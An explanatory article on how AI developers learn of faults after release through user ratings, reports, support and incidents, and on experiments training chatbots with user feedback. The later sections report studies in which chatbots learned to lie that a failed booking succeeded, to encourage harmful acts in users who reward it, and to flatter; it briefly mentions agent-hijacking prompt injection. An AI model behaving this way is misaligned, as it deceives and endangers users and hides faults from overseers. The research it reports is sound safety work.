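# User feedback and incident response as ways of finding risks in deployed AI systems

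## How complaints and incidents reach an AI developer

User feedback and incident response are two ways an AI developer learns about faults after release. The most relevant systems here are chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before releasing a new version, the developer runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests without live users. It may then run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. However, people can only write tests for faults they have thought of, and a small A/B test can easily miss a fault that is rare or that users enjoy.

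Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by a user, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment or a report. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from what users do or say, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the answer, growing upset or leaving. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to interpret, since a user who leaves may have got what they came for. Analysing it at scale often requires an AI judge, a language model that assesses another model's responses or conversations.

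An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, and which calls for a response. Most complaints do not stem from incidents, and it is difficult to find the ones that do.

### The channels

The easiest way for a user to give feedback is to click one of the two buttons under a response. ChatGPT and Claude have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Gemini has "Good response" and "Bad response", and according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the user can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. The click is useful because the conversation is sent with it, since staff could learn almost nothing from the click alone.

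Report forms require more from users. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to report a safety problem by pressing thumbs-down, tapping "Select an issue" and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". Shared links, advertisements and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) have separate reporting menus, and there is also a general web form. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* gives an email address for safety issues and requests enough detail to replicate the problem. It also links to a form for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model past its safety measures across many different harmful requests. The next section discusses whether ordinary users manage to use these channels.

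Sending a report does not guarantee an answer. In *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, OpenAI commits to reviewing reports as quickly as possible and telling people about any resulting enforcement "as appropriate". In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form by reporting 20 ChatGPT responses about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, one reply had arrived after two weeks, and it did not indicate which report it was answering. The test used one account on one day and measured only replies, so somebody at OpenAI may still have read all 20 reports.

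Coding assistants collect feedback through typed commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, `/feedback` sends the company the full conversation history, including code, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. During a series of faults in 2025, the company pointed users to a similar command, `/bug`. Claude Code also shows a short survey, "How is Claude doing this session?", which records only the rating. A second prompt may then ask for permission to upload the transcript. The `/feedback` command is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so a fault that affects only one of those services should produce fewer direct reports.

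Customer support yields fewer cases, but staff can ask follow-up questions. At Anthropic, a user first chats with an automated assistant called Fin, and then a human specialist investigates and replies. The response time depends on the customer's plan and the severity of the issue.

Social media is the messiest channel because a post may include a screenshot but rarely gives staff the full conversation or a way to look it up. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults from 2025, that it knew complaints were rising online but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

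Automated detection can find misuse without a complaint. OpenAI scans prompts, responses and uploaded files for harmful content, using methods that include classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Human reviewers may then look at what the software flags. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but that figure counts users who broke the company's rules, including its rules on which countries it serves. Misuse detection may miss a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a well-meaning person, because the user has done nothing wrong.

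Outside researchers deliberately look for faults, sometimes for money. OpenAI's security bounty paid for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are dangerous but aren't conventional security flaws. One example is text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. General jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms. Anthropic has a public disclosure form for security flaws and private bounties. Researchers' reports tend to be the easiest to act on, since the researcher has already worked out how to reproduce the fault, but they are limited to what the rules reward.

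### What happens to a rated conversation

In practice, most of these channels depend on whether staff may read the conversation. By default, Anthropic bars its employees from accessing consumer conversations unless the user has shared the conversation as feedback or designated staff need it to enforce the usage policy. OpenAI lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may open user content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshooting, to handle legal matters, and to improve models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI logs every access.

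A rating changes these defaults. The table gives the terms for consumer accounts in late 2026, taken from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its privacy hub.

| Company and product | What goes with the rating | Storage | Human review | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | The entire conversation | No period given for feedback | Authorised staff and contractors, for the listed reasons | Possible, even after the user has opted out |
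| Anthropic, Claude | The entire conversation, with any content, custom styles and preferences | Up to 5 years | Staff, after removal of the user's ID | Possible, where the law permits |
| Google, Gemini | The conversation, with uploads and data from connected apps | Up to 3 years once reviewed | Specially trained teams | Possible |

Pressing thumbs-down over a wrong date can let Google keep a user's chats for longer than the user may expect. Under the company's terms, if a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting and sends no feedback, Google holds each chat for 72 hours and does not train its models on it. If the same user rates a response, the feedback includes the last 24 hours of chats, and Google may keep what it reviews for up to three years.

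OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and its testing page for developers shows a thumbs-down button only if the customer's organisation has enabled sharing with OpenAI. Anthropic stores rated conversations from commercial accounts for up to five years, as it does for consumers.

Under these rules, engineers can most easily read the conversations that somebody chose to rate or report. Anthropic said in the 2025 post-mortem that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the unreported interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs.

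### The incident cycle

Once a report arrives, a well-run response has seven steps: detection, triage, escalation, containment, repair, post-mortem and a new test. The following invented example illustrates them in order.

A chatbot helps parents work out doses of a fever medicine, at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It used to ask for the unit when a parent left it out, but since an update it assumes kilograms. A mother in Ohio types that her son weighs 44, meaning pounds, and the chatbot answers 660 milligrams. The boy weighs 20 kilograms and should get 300 milligrams. The mother detects the error only because she has the box to hand and checks it. She presses thumbs-down and writes that the answer is double what the label allows.

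Triage means sorting incoming reports by severity and credibility. For example, a reviewer ranks a report that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine above the day's complaints about tone, because the error could harm a child. To check the report, the reviewer asks the chatbot the same question ten times and gets the wrong dose in seven answers. Escalation means passing a report to people with the authority to act on it, inside or outside the company. In this example, the report goes to the manager on call, who can change the live product.

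Containment limits the damage before anyone fully understands the cause. The developer can quickly edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, so that the model must ask for the unit. A more drastic step is to roll back to the earlier version. Repair takes longer because engineers have to trace the fault, here to a batch of new training data, and retrain the model without it.

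The team then writes a post-mortem, which explains what caused the incident, how it was detected and repaired, and what will change. In this one, they find that every dosing question in their offline evaluations had stated the unit, so the faulty model passed them all. They write 200 new questions with weights in pounds, in stones and with no unit. From June on, the team treats the fault as a known risk and checks each version's score on these questions before release. No version goes out until it handles them.

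The team has to judge how broad to make the new test. If they added only the mother's question, a later model could pass the test and still mistake months for years in other questions about a baby's age. Real developers face the same choice. Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters after Thai and Chinese script appeared in some of Claude's English answers. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

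### Ratings as a monitor and as a reward

A thumbs-down can lead a reviewer to read the conversation, as it did in the dosing case. The developer can also use the rating in training, which changes the model itself.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores called reward signals. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this over many prompts shapes the model's general habits. Developers usually combine several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the relative weights matter a great deal. Users have not yet rated the new responses, so a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings generally needs a second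 model to predict how users would rate them.

The weights given to accuracy and user approval can change which answer training favours. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while answer B, which is more flattering and less true, scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, A wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy carries 40%, B wins by 0.78 to 0.66, and training pushes the model towards B, even though nobody decided that flattery was good.

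A mistaken rating does much more harm when ratings are used as a training reward than when staff use them for monitoring. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a correct but unwelcome answer, a reviewer monitoring the ratings loses a minute. But if thousands of users do this and the ratings are a reward, the model learns to avoid unwelcome answers for everybody. OpenAI holds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but also that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Ratings are therefore a decent way to find problems but risky to optimise.

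Using feedback for training can also make it less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI monitors feedback in bulk by looking at total thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts in its A/B tests. But if the new version was trained to earn thumbs-up, a good score is weak evidence that it is better, because the score may only show that the training worked.

Company policies rarely distinguish between using feedback to train models and using it to monitor them. Permission to "train" on a rated conversation could cover using the rating as a reward signal or building a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The Claude Code survey is an exception. Anthropic rules out training on the ratings and on any transcripts shared after them, so it can use them only for monitoring.

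### Precision, recall and base rates

Any monitor, whether a button or a classifier, flags some conversations and not others. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that get flagged. The base rate, which is how common the problem is, strongly affects precision.

When a harm is rare, even a good classifier flags mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a serious harm, a base rate of 0.1%. A classifier with 80% recall catches 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, it adds 999 false alarms. Reviewers then have 1,079 flagged conversations, of which 80 are real, so precision is about 7%. If the harm were ten times as common, the same classifier would reach a precision of about 45%.

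Thumbs-down ratings can have lower precision and lower recall. Suppose users press the button in 500 of those 100,000 conversations, mostly because the answers were dull or mistaken, and 5 of the 500 involve the serious harm. Precision is then 1% and recall is 5%.

Staff can easily measure a monitor's precision by reading the conversations it flagged and counting how many are harmful. Recall is much harder to measure because the harmful conversations it missed are among the unflagged ones. In the classifier example, 20 of the 98,921 unflagged conversations are harmful, so a reviewer picking at random would have to read about 5,000 to expect to find one. Under rules like Anthropic's, staff are by default not allowed to open those conversations.

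## What inspections of feedback forms and tests with users found

The share of harms that user reports catch depends partly on the form. A user who gets a harmful answer has to know that a reporting channel exists, find it, and choose an option that describes what went wrong. If many people fail at any of these steps, the developer learns of only a small share of the harms.

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied these steps in a collaboration between the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay. They inspected existing products, had eBay staff review some of them, and then watched eBay users try a prototype.

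### An inspection of 40 products

The researchers chose mostly popular products with generative AI features and a free English version. They included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and the AI summaries in Google Search. Of the 40 products they inspected, 8, including Yelp's AI Assistant, had no way to give feedback on the AI feature. They classified the other 32 along 16 dimensions, such as where users start giving feedback, whether they can undo a rating, and whether harm and bias are among the first reasons offered.

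Many of these products come from large companies with plenty of designers, so smaller products may well do worse. The example screenshots date from March 2025, and companies may have changed their forms since.

Every form that listed reasons for a bad rating included the quality of the answer, such as its accuracy or tone. Only some also listed harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put these options in a second-level menu. The options available affect what the developer can count. In the earlier dosing example, the mother would probably choose "inaccurate" if the form had no option for harm, and her report would be grouped with complaints about wrong dates until somebody read her comment.

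Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, reviewed 12 of the products. Each employee watched recordings of three feedback forms in use and rated them on a four-point scale against 11 usability criteria, such as how easy the form was to find and how clear its wording was, so each product received about six reviews. The dedicated chatbots did no better than the shopping tools. The reviews are useful for showing where professionals expect users to struggle, but watching users might reveal different problems.

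### Where people take a serious problem

For the user tests, 13 eBay customers in the United States tried a clickable prototype over Zoom. Each got one of four AI features and one of ten invented problems, such as a biased or offensive answer. The researchers asked them to show how they would report the problem to eBay while thinking aloud.

Participants readily chose the thumbs buttons when the answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. But when they saw the problem as serious or technical, some instead opened the three-dot menu to find a report option, looked for customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. They were especially likely to do this if they thought the thumbs were a simple vote and did not expect them to open a detailed form.

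This finding matters most for safety because a company may put its safety options behind the thumbs-down button, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Users who think thumbs-down means "I didn't like this" may never see the "Safety or Legal concern" option. So if OpenAI found few safety complaints among its thumbs-down ratings, it could not conclude that few users had received harmful answers.

The study had 13 participants, so it can show that people behave this way but not how often. They were 36 to 70 years old, and five used eBay's AI features less than once a year, so regular chatbot users may know better what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do. The problems were also imaginary, and someone a chatbot has actually harmed may search harder for a report button or just close the app.

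### Obstacles after the first click

Some products had a separate entry point for legal complaints, with more steps and far too much text, some of it about the company's other products. Some menus listed "Send Feedback" next to "Report Violation", and others offered only "Report", without explaining what it was for.

Giving feedback was sometimes harder on a phone. Users sometimes had to press and hold the answer to open a menu, and in some cases they could give feedback on the web but not in the mobile version. A developer could therefore see fewer complaints from phone users simply because complaining is harder there.

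Vague labels make the reports harder to interpret. The eBay reviewers objected to reasons such as "Being lazy", "overactive refusal" and "text rendering". In the prototype, participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not online threats such as harassment. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Many participants doubted that they could judge whether something broke privacy or copyright law. The number of clicks on a label is therefore a poor measure of how common that harm is.

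Most participants were also unsure whether they could select several reasons, or wrongly assumed that they couldn't. Users might therefore report an answer that was both false and offensive for only one of those reasons.

Some participants doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. Most of the products didn't explain what happens to feedback, who sees it or what data goes with it. Some sent the rating to the company before showing the privacy notice. Participants said the prototype gave them more confidence because it was clearly built for AI features, but people are often polite about a design when its makers are on the call.

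### Which recommendations the researchers tested

Frik and colleagues turned their results into a template for companies. The evidence behind its main recommendations varies a good deal.

| Recommendation | Evidence from the 13 users |
|---|---|
| Put high-contrast thumbs below the answer, with a bold label | Tested. Everyone noticed thumbs in this position, and most alternatives, such as five stars, did worse |
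| Add a separate "Report a problem" route, for example in a menu | Indirect. Some participants looked for one there, but a flag beside the thumbs confused some people |
| Offer six to eight preset reasons, including harm and bias | Tested with eight, which most participants found reasonable |
| Use the labels "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful" | Proposed after participants mixed up the earlier labels |
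| Add an optional comment box for any kind of remark | Tested. Some participants misread the first wording, so the researchers changed it |
| Let users withdraw feedback for a few seconds | Tested. Many overlooked the link, though several thought it could be useful |
| Use the same form on web and mobile | None. This comes from the inspection and the staff reviews |
| Give each part of a complex answer its own thumbs | Not fully tested |

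The researchers did not test the final template as a whole or measure whether it brings in more safety reports from a live product. Measuring that would take an A/B test of the old form against the new one, which eBay could run because it plans to base a new feedback form on the prototype. eBay funded the study, employs two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, but the researchers from outside the company ran the user tests.

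The advice on where to put the report option is the hardest to settle, because the researchers suggest a menu as a place for "Report a problem" even though they found that people have more trouble noticing feedback options there. A menu may suit people who already want to report something and look for a way to do it, but it will be little help to someone who has never thought of reporting a chatbot.

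They also advise companies to reword or remove preset reasons that users rarely choose, but to keep the ones about harm. This seems right, because harm is rarer than other problems. Even if users choose "harmful" only twice in a month, those may be the two reports that staff most need to read.

### Who gives feedback, and about what

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons but only 29% had written a comment through the feedback form. The 76% can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users, because the researchers screened some of the respondents for having given feedback. The respondents were also early adopters, and over three quarters were under 35. Still, most of those who had used the buttons had never written a comment, which makes triage easier than a click alone.

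The researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they did so. They gave a motive one point each time a respondent selected it and two more if it was the respondent's main motive. "To contribute to AI development" came first with 159 points, and reporting a technical issue got 74. Expressing social or ethical concerns got 32, the fewest of any named motive and about 7% of the total, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback on harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT and had held a contest with $500 in credits for the winners.

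Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface itself leads people to give quick, individual judgements of performance, since users cannot discuss a response with each other or revise their feedback later. That is plausible, but their survey cannot rule out the simpler explanation that users see far more wrong or clumsy answers than harmful ones. A company could test between the two explanations by giving randomly chosen users a form with prominent harm options and checking whether reports of harm increase.

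Some evidence suggests that design can change what people write. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (*Feedback by Design*, 2026) built a chat interface with added prompts and tools for giving feedback, and had 20 people do one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. The participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the new interface. However, they were giving feedback to the chatbot during a task, such as a correction to a draft, so the result may not apply to reports of harm.

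Both studies suggest that inexperienced users are less likely to give feedback. In the ChatGPT survey, daily users were more likely to rate responses, and people who had used other AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Of the 78 people who explained why they had never given feedback, 27 had not known that they could. Sharma and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, and the five with little experience of complex tasks tended to abandon a bad conversation because they did not realise they could give feedback. Inexperienced users may therefore be among the least likely to report a serious error, such as a chatbot giving them a scammer's phone number as their bank's.

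People who don't use the chatbot can't use its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. For example, if ChatGPT falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the applicant would have to find out about the answer and then find OpenAI's general web form to report it.

Complaints also go to places where the developer may not see them. In the survey, 103 people had given feedback about ChatGPT outside its interface. Of these, 42 had used Twitter (now X), and only 10 had contacted OpenAI directly.

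### How many responses users rate

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how many of their chatbots' responses users rate. Two studies of other systems give a rough idea.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 fairly active users had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, across about 2% of the conversations. Nam and colleagues attributed the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Consumers using an assistant in their free time might rate more often, since they have no work to interrupt, or less often, since they have no colleagues at Google who would benefit.

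The rate was much higher for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that 19% of conversations contained one. Even so, users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. These users had agreed to share their conversations for research, so they were probably more willing than most to help. BlenderBot 3 is also several generations old.

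Data from BlenderBot 3 also allow a rough estimate of how well users catch bad messages. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) judge samples of the messages, using the majority verdict of three workers for each message. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, whereas users had flagged only 0.1% as inappropriate. The crowdworkers also rated 46% of the flagged messages as good, so by their standard at most 54% of the flags were correct.

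Of every 100,000 messages, about 1,100 are inappropriate. Users flag about 100 messages as inappropriate, and at most 54 of those really are. Precision is therefore at most 54%, and recall is at most about 5% (54 of 1,100). The crowdworkers were not part of the conversations and may have missed why a remark was hurtful. Some users may also have disliked an inappropriate message but ticked "off topic" or "nonsensical" instead. But even if the true recall were four times as high, users would have left about 80% of the inappropriate messages unflagged.

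The few people who rate conversations are unlikely to be typical. Claude users choose whether to give a rating, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of Claude conversations, cautions that rated conversations may over-represent both the very good and the very bad. Having more of the very bad ones would help developers find faults, but developers cannot assume that the share of harmful conversations is the same across the whole product.

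### User reports in companion apps

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four companion services to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year. The table shows how many user reports worldwide each service confirmed as breaches of its own rules, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

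| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm | Dedicated trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | Not in its rules | 47 | Not in its rules | 0 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Character.AI's 642 self-harm reports come to about seven a day. Without knowing how many conversations took place or how many reports the company rejected, nobody can tell whether its product was more dangerous than the others. It may just have had more users, an easier reporting form, or more staff to confirm reports. Nomi confirmed four reports in three months, but it had seven employees, none dedicated to safety.

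The counts also depend on what each company forbids. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so if a user reported a companion for encouraging it, the company would not count that as a breach. All 47 of its reports about child abuse material concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, who are people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content, so it confirmed none from ordinary users.

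Character.AI and Chai told the regulator eSafety that when users reported images of abuse, self-harm or pornography, they removed the content and banned the account. These steps can stop a person who misuses the service, but they do not fix a companion that encourages self-harm, since the next user gets the same model. Chai later said it had upgraded its reporting system. eSafety did not independently verify the companies' answers.

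In 2026 eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Among those who had used an AI companion or assistant, 47% said one had made them feel something negative, such as upset, worried or unsafe. Of these, 10% told the chatbot so every time or most times, and another 35% some of the time. A child who types "that made me feel horrible" may well think they have complained, but the company will only find out if its staff or software examine the chat.

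## Experiments on what ratings measure and on training with them

Users may press feedback buttons for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the answer. Some of the best evidence comes from Meta, which has tried to train chatbots on its users' reactions and published what went wrong.

### Predicting a thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. The goal was engagement, which Meta measured in week-long A/B tests as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who did).

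To score new responses, Meta trained classifiers to predict users' reactions. Each classifier reads the character's instructions, the conversation so far and a response. It then gives a probability, p, that the user will react in a particular way, such as pressing thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes. During training, the classifier makes predictions about past responses and receives a penalty, called a loss, for each one:

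loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

Here s is 1 if the user reacted that way and 0 if not, so only one of the two terms counts each time. If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is about 0.11 when the user gives one and about 2.3 when they don't. Training minimizes the average loss, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards the actual rates at which users react.

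The formula does not depend on whether the response was true or safe. For a thumbs-up, s = 0 both when a user disliked the answer and when a user just put the phone down. The "continue" signal counts a reply of "that's wrong" as positive, because the user has continued the conversation.

Meta also tried predicting "love" emojis, thumbs-down and written comments, but it used only the thumbs-up and "continue" classifiers, which had performed most reliably. In a small study, both agreed well with the main reward model, which Meta had trained on paid annotators' choices between pairs of responses.

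### Four biases in the reactions

Users often don't give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but wait until it gives a concrete answer. A classifier trained on these delayed ratings therefore favours wordy answers over questions. In the earlier dosing example, few parents would give the chatbot a thumbs-up for asking whether a weight was in pounds or kilograms, so training on thumbs-up could bring the fault back.

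Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The classifier then learns to associate flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, which became notorious with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The other two biases come from the context. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict ratings fairly well from the activity alone, without assessing the quality of the response. It can also rely too much on how pleased the user seemed in earlier turns, and may therefore give a high score to a poor answer at the end of a warm conversation.

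These context biases should distort the results less when a developer compares several responses to the same message, since the activity and earlier turns are the same for all of them. The preference for wordy answers and affectionate goodbyes would remain. Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of any of the four biases, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

### The V12 experiment

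With the twelfth version, V12, Meta optimised a predicted reaction too hard. Meta tracked how often its reward models preferred a new version's responses to the previous version's. Successful versions typically won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7% on traffic from real users but only 43.7% on traffic from internal testers.

V12 did poorly in its live A/B test. It raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, whereas V11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%. V12 also used far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two rates, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the 65% limit, and engagement rose again.

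Because of the four biases, Meta decided after V12 to use the thumbs-up and "continue" classifiers only to help select training data, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. In the selection method, called rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to a real user's message, the reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This is safer because the classifiers only choose among a few responses from an existing model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model changes over many steps and can drift towards whatever the classifier overrates. Selection can still pass on a bias, but it should do so more slowly.

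V12 is ambiguous evidence against thumbs-up ratings in particular, because the main reward came from the annotators' preferences and Nie and colleagues do not separate out what the user signals contributed. Meta noticed the problem because engagement did not rise, so V12 would have counted as a success if it had kept people chatting longer by flattering them.

### Simulated users who reward harm

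*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on user feedback could produce much worse behaviour than overusing emojis. The researchers used simulated users, partly because an experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its responses. The researchers then trained the model towards the well-rated responses and away from the badly rated ones.

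In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and gave good ratings if it supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to play down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

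The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This fault is very hard for a developer to see in ratings, because if 2,000 of 100,000 users get dangerous advice and like it, the average rating goes up.

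The safeguards worked only partly. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. When an AI judge removed harmful conversations before training, the chatbot in the booking setting no longer lied about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and models trained with extra safety data sometimes scored better than the original model while still giving harmful advice.

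The main weakness is that the researchers designed some simulated users to reward harm. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users would do the same, but they concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is.

### Love reactions from real users

Six months later, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported a test on real people in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They studied the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji, in Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users gave it to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict the reaction, and used the classifier in two ways.

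The researchers first used the predictor as an offline evaluation. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged the predicted chance of a Love reaction for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions during A/B tests. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn Love reactions, which is probably one reason the correlation was so high.

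The researchers then used the classifier as a reward signal. They trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight on Love. With a weight of 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7% in a live A/B test. With 0.3, they rose by 28%, but the scores for helpfulness and safety fell and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. When the researchers optimised too hard for Love, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

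The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores. That reward may also help explain why they reported gushing farewells, whereas Williams and colleagues, who mostly trained on user feedback alone in their 2024 experiments, reported a chatbot that lied.

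Love reactions were correlated with whether Meta's users came back. When the share of responses with a Love reaction on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people may return to a chatbot that is bad for them.

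### How people rate flattering advice

Controlled experiments can show whether people rate an answer highly even when it makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first version, released in 2025 under the same title, reported two experiments with 1,604 people.

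In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI response that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either affirm or disapprove of what the participant had done.

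Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. But they also felt more justified and were less willing to apologise or make amends. This willingness was 10% lower in the live chats and 21% and 28% lower in the imagined disputes. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they would have had no reason to report it.

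In the live chats, the difference in quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. A reviewer reading a handful of conversations would hardly notice this, but a training process that compares thousands of responses could easily detect it. People rated a response lower when they were told it came from an AI, but the response influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral responses as approval. The higher ratings for flattering responses may therefore come more from people disliking criticism than from their liking flattery, though a reward signal based on these ratings would favour flattery either way. The researchers also asked everyone for a rating after a single session, whereas real users choose whether to rate and may grow tired of flattery after a month.

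*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who felt manipulated by its flattery, stopped talking to it about personal matters and used it only for practical tasks. Ratings could miss this reaction almost entirely, because if people who dislike flattery stop having personal conversations, the ratings of those conversations increasingly come from people who like flattery.

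### Sycophancy without user ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training chatbots on what people like makes them flatter users. It used three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, then from example answers, and then usually from pairs of better and worse answers. People usually blame this last stage, preference training, for the flattery.

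The researchers gave each copy three tests of sycophancy, for nine comparisons in total. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers may matter more, because the models are trained on many more of them and the most sycophantic datasets all consisted of example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence about the first stage of training alone as mixed, because an early finding of sycophancy at that stage did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

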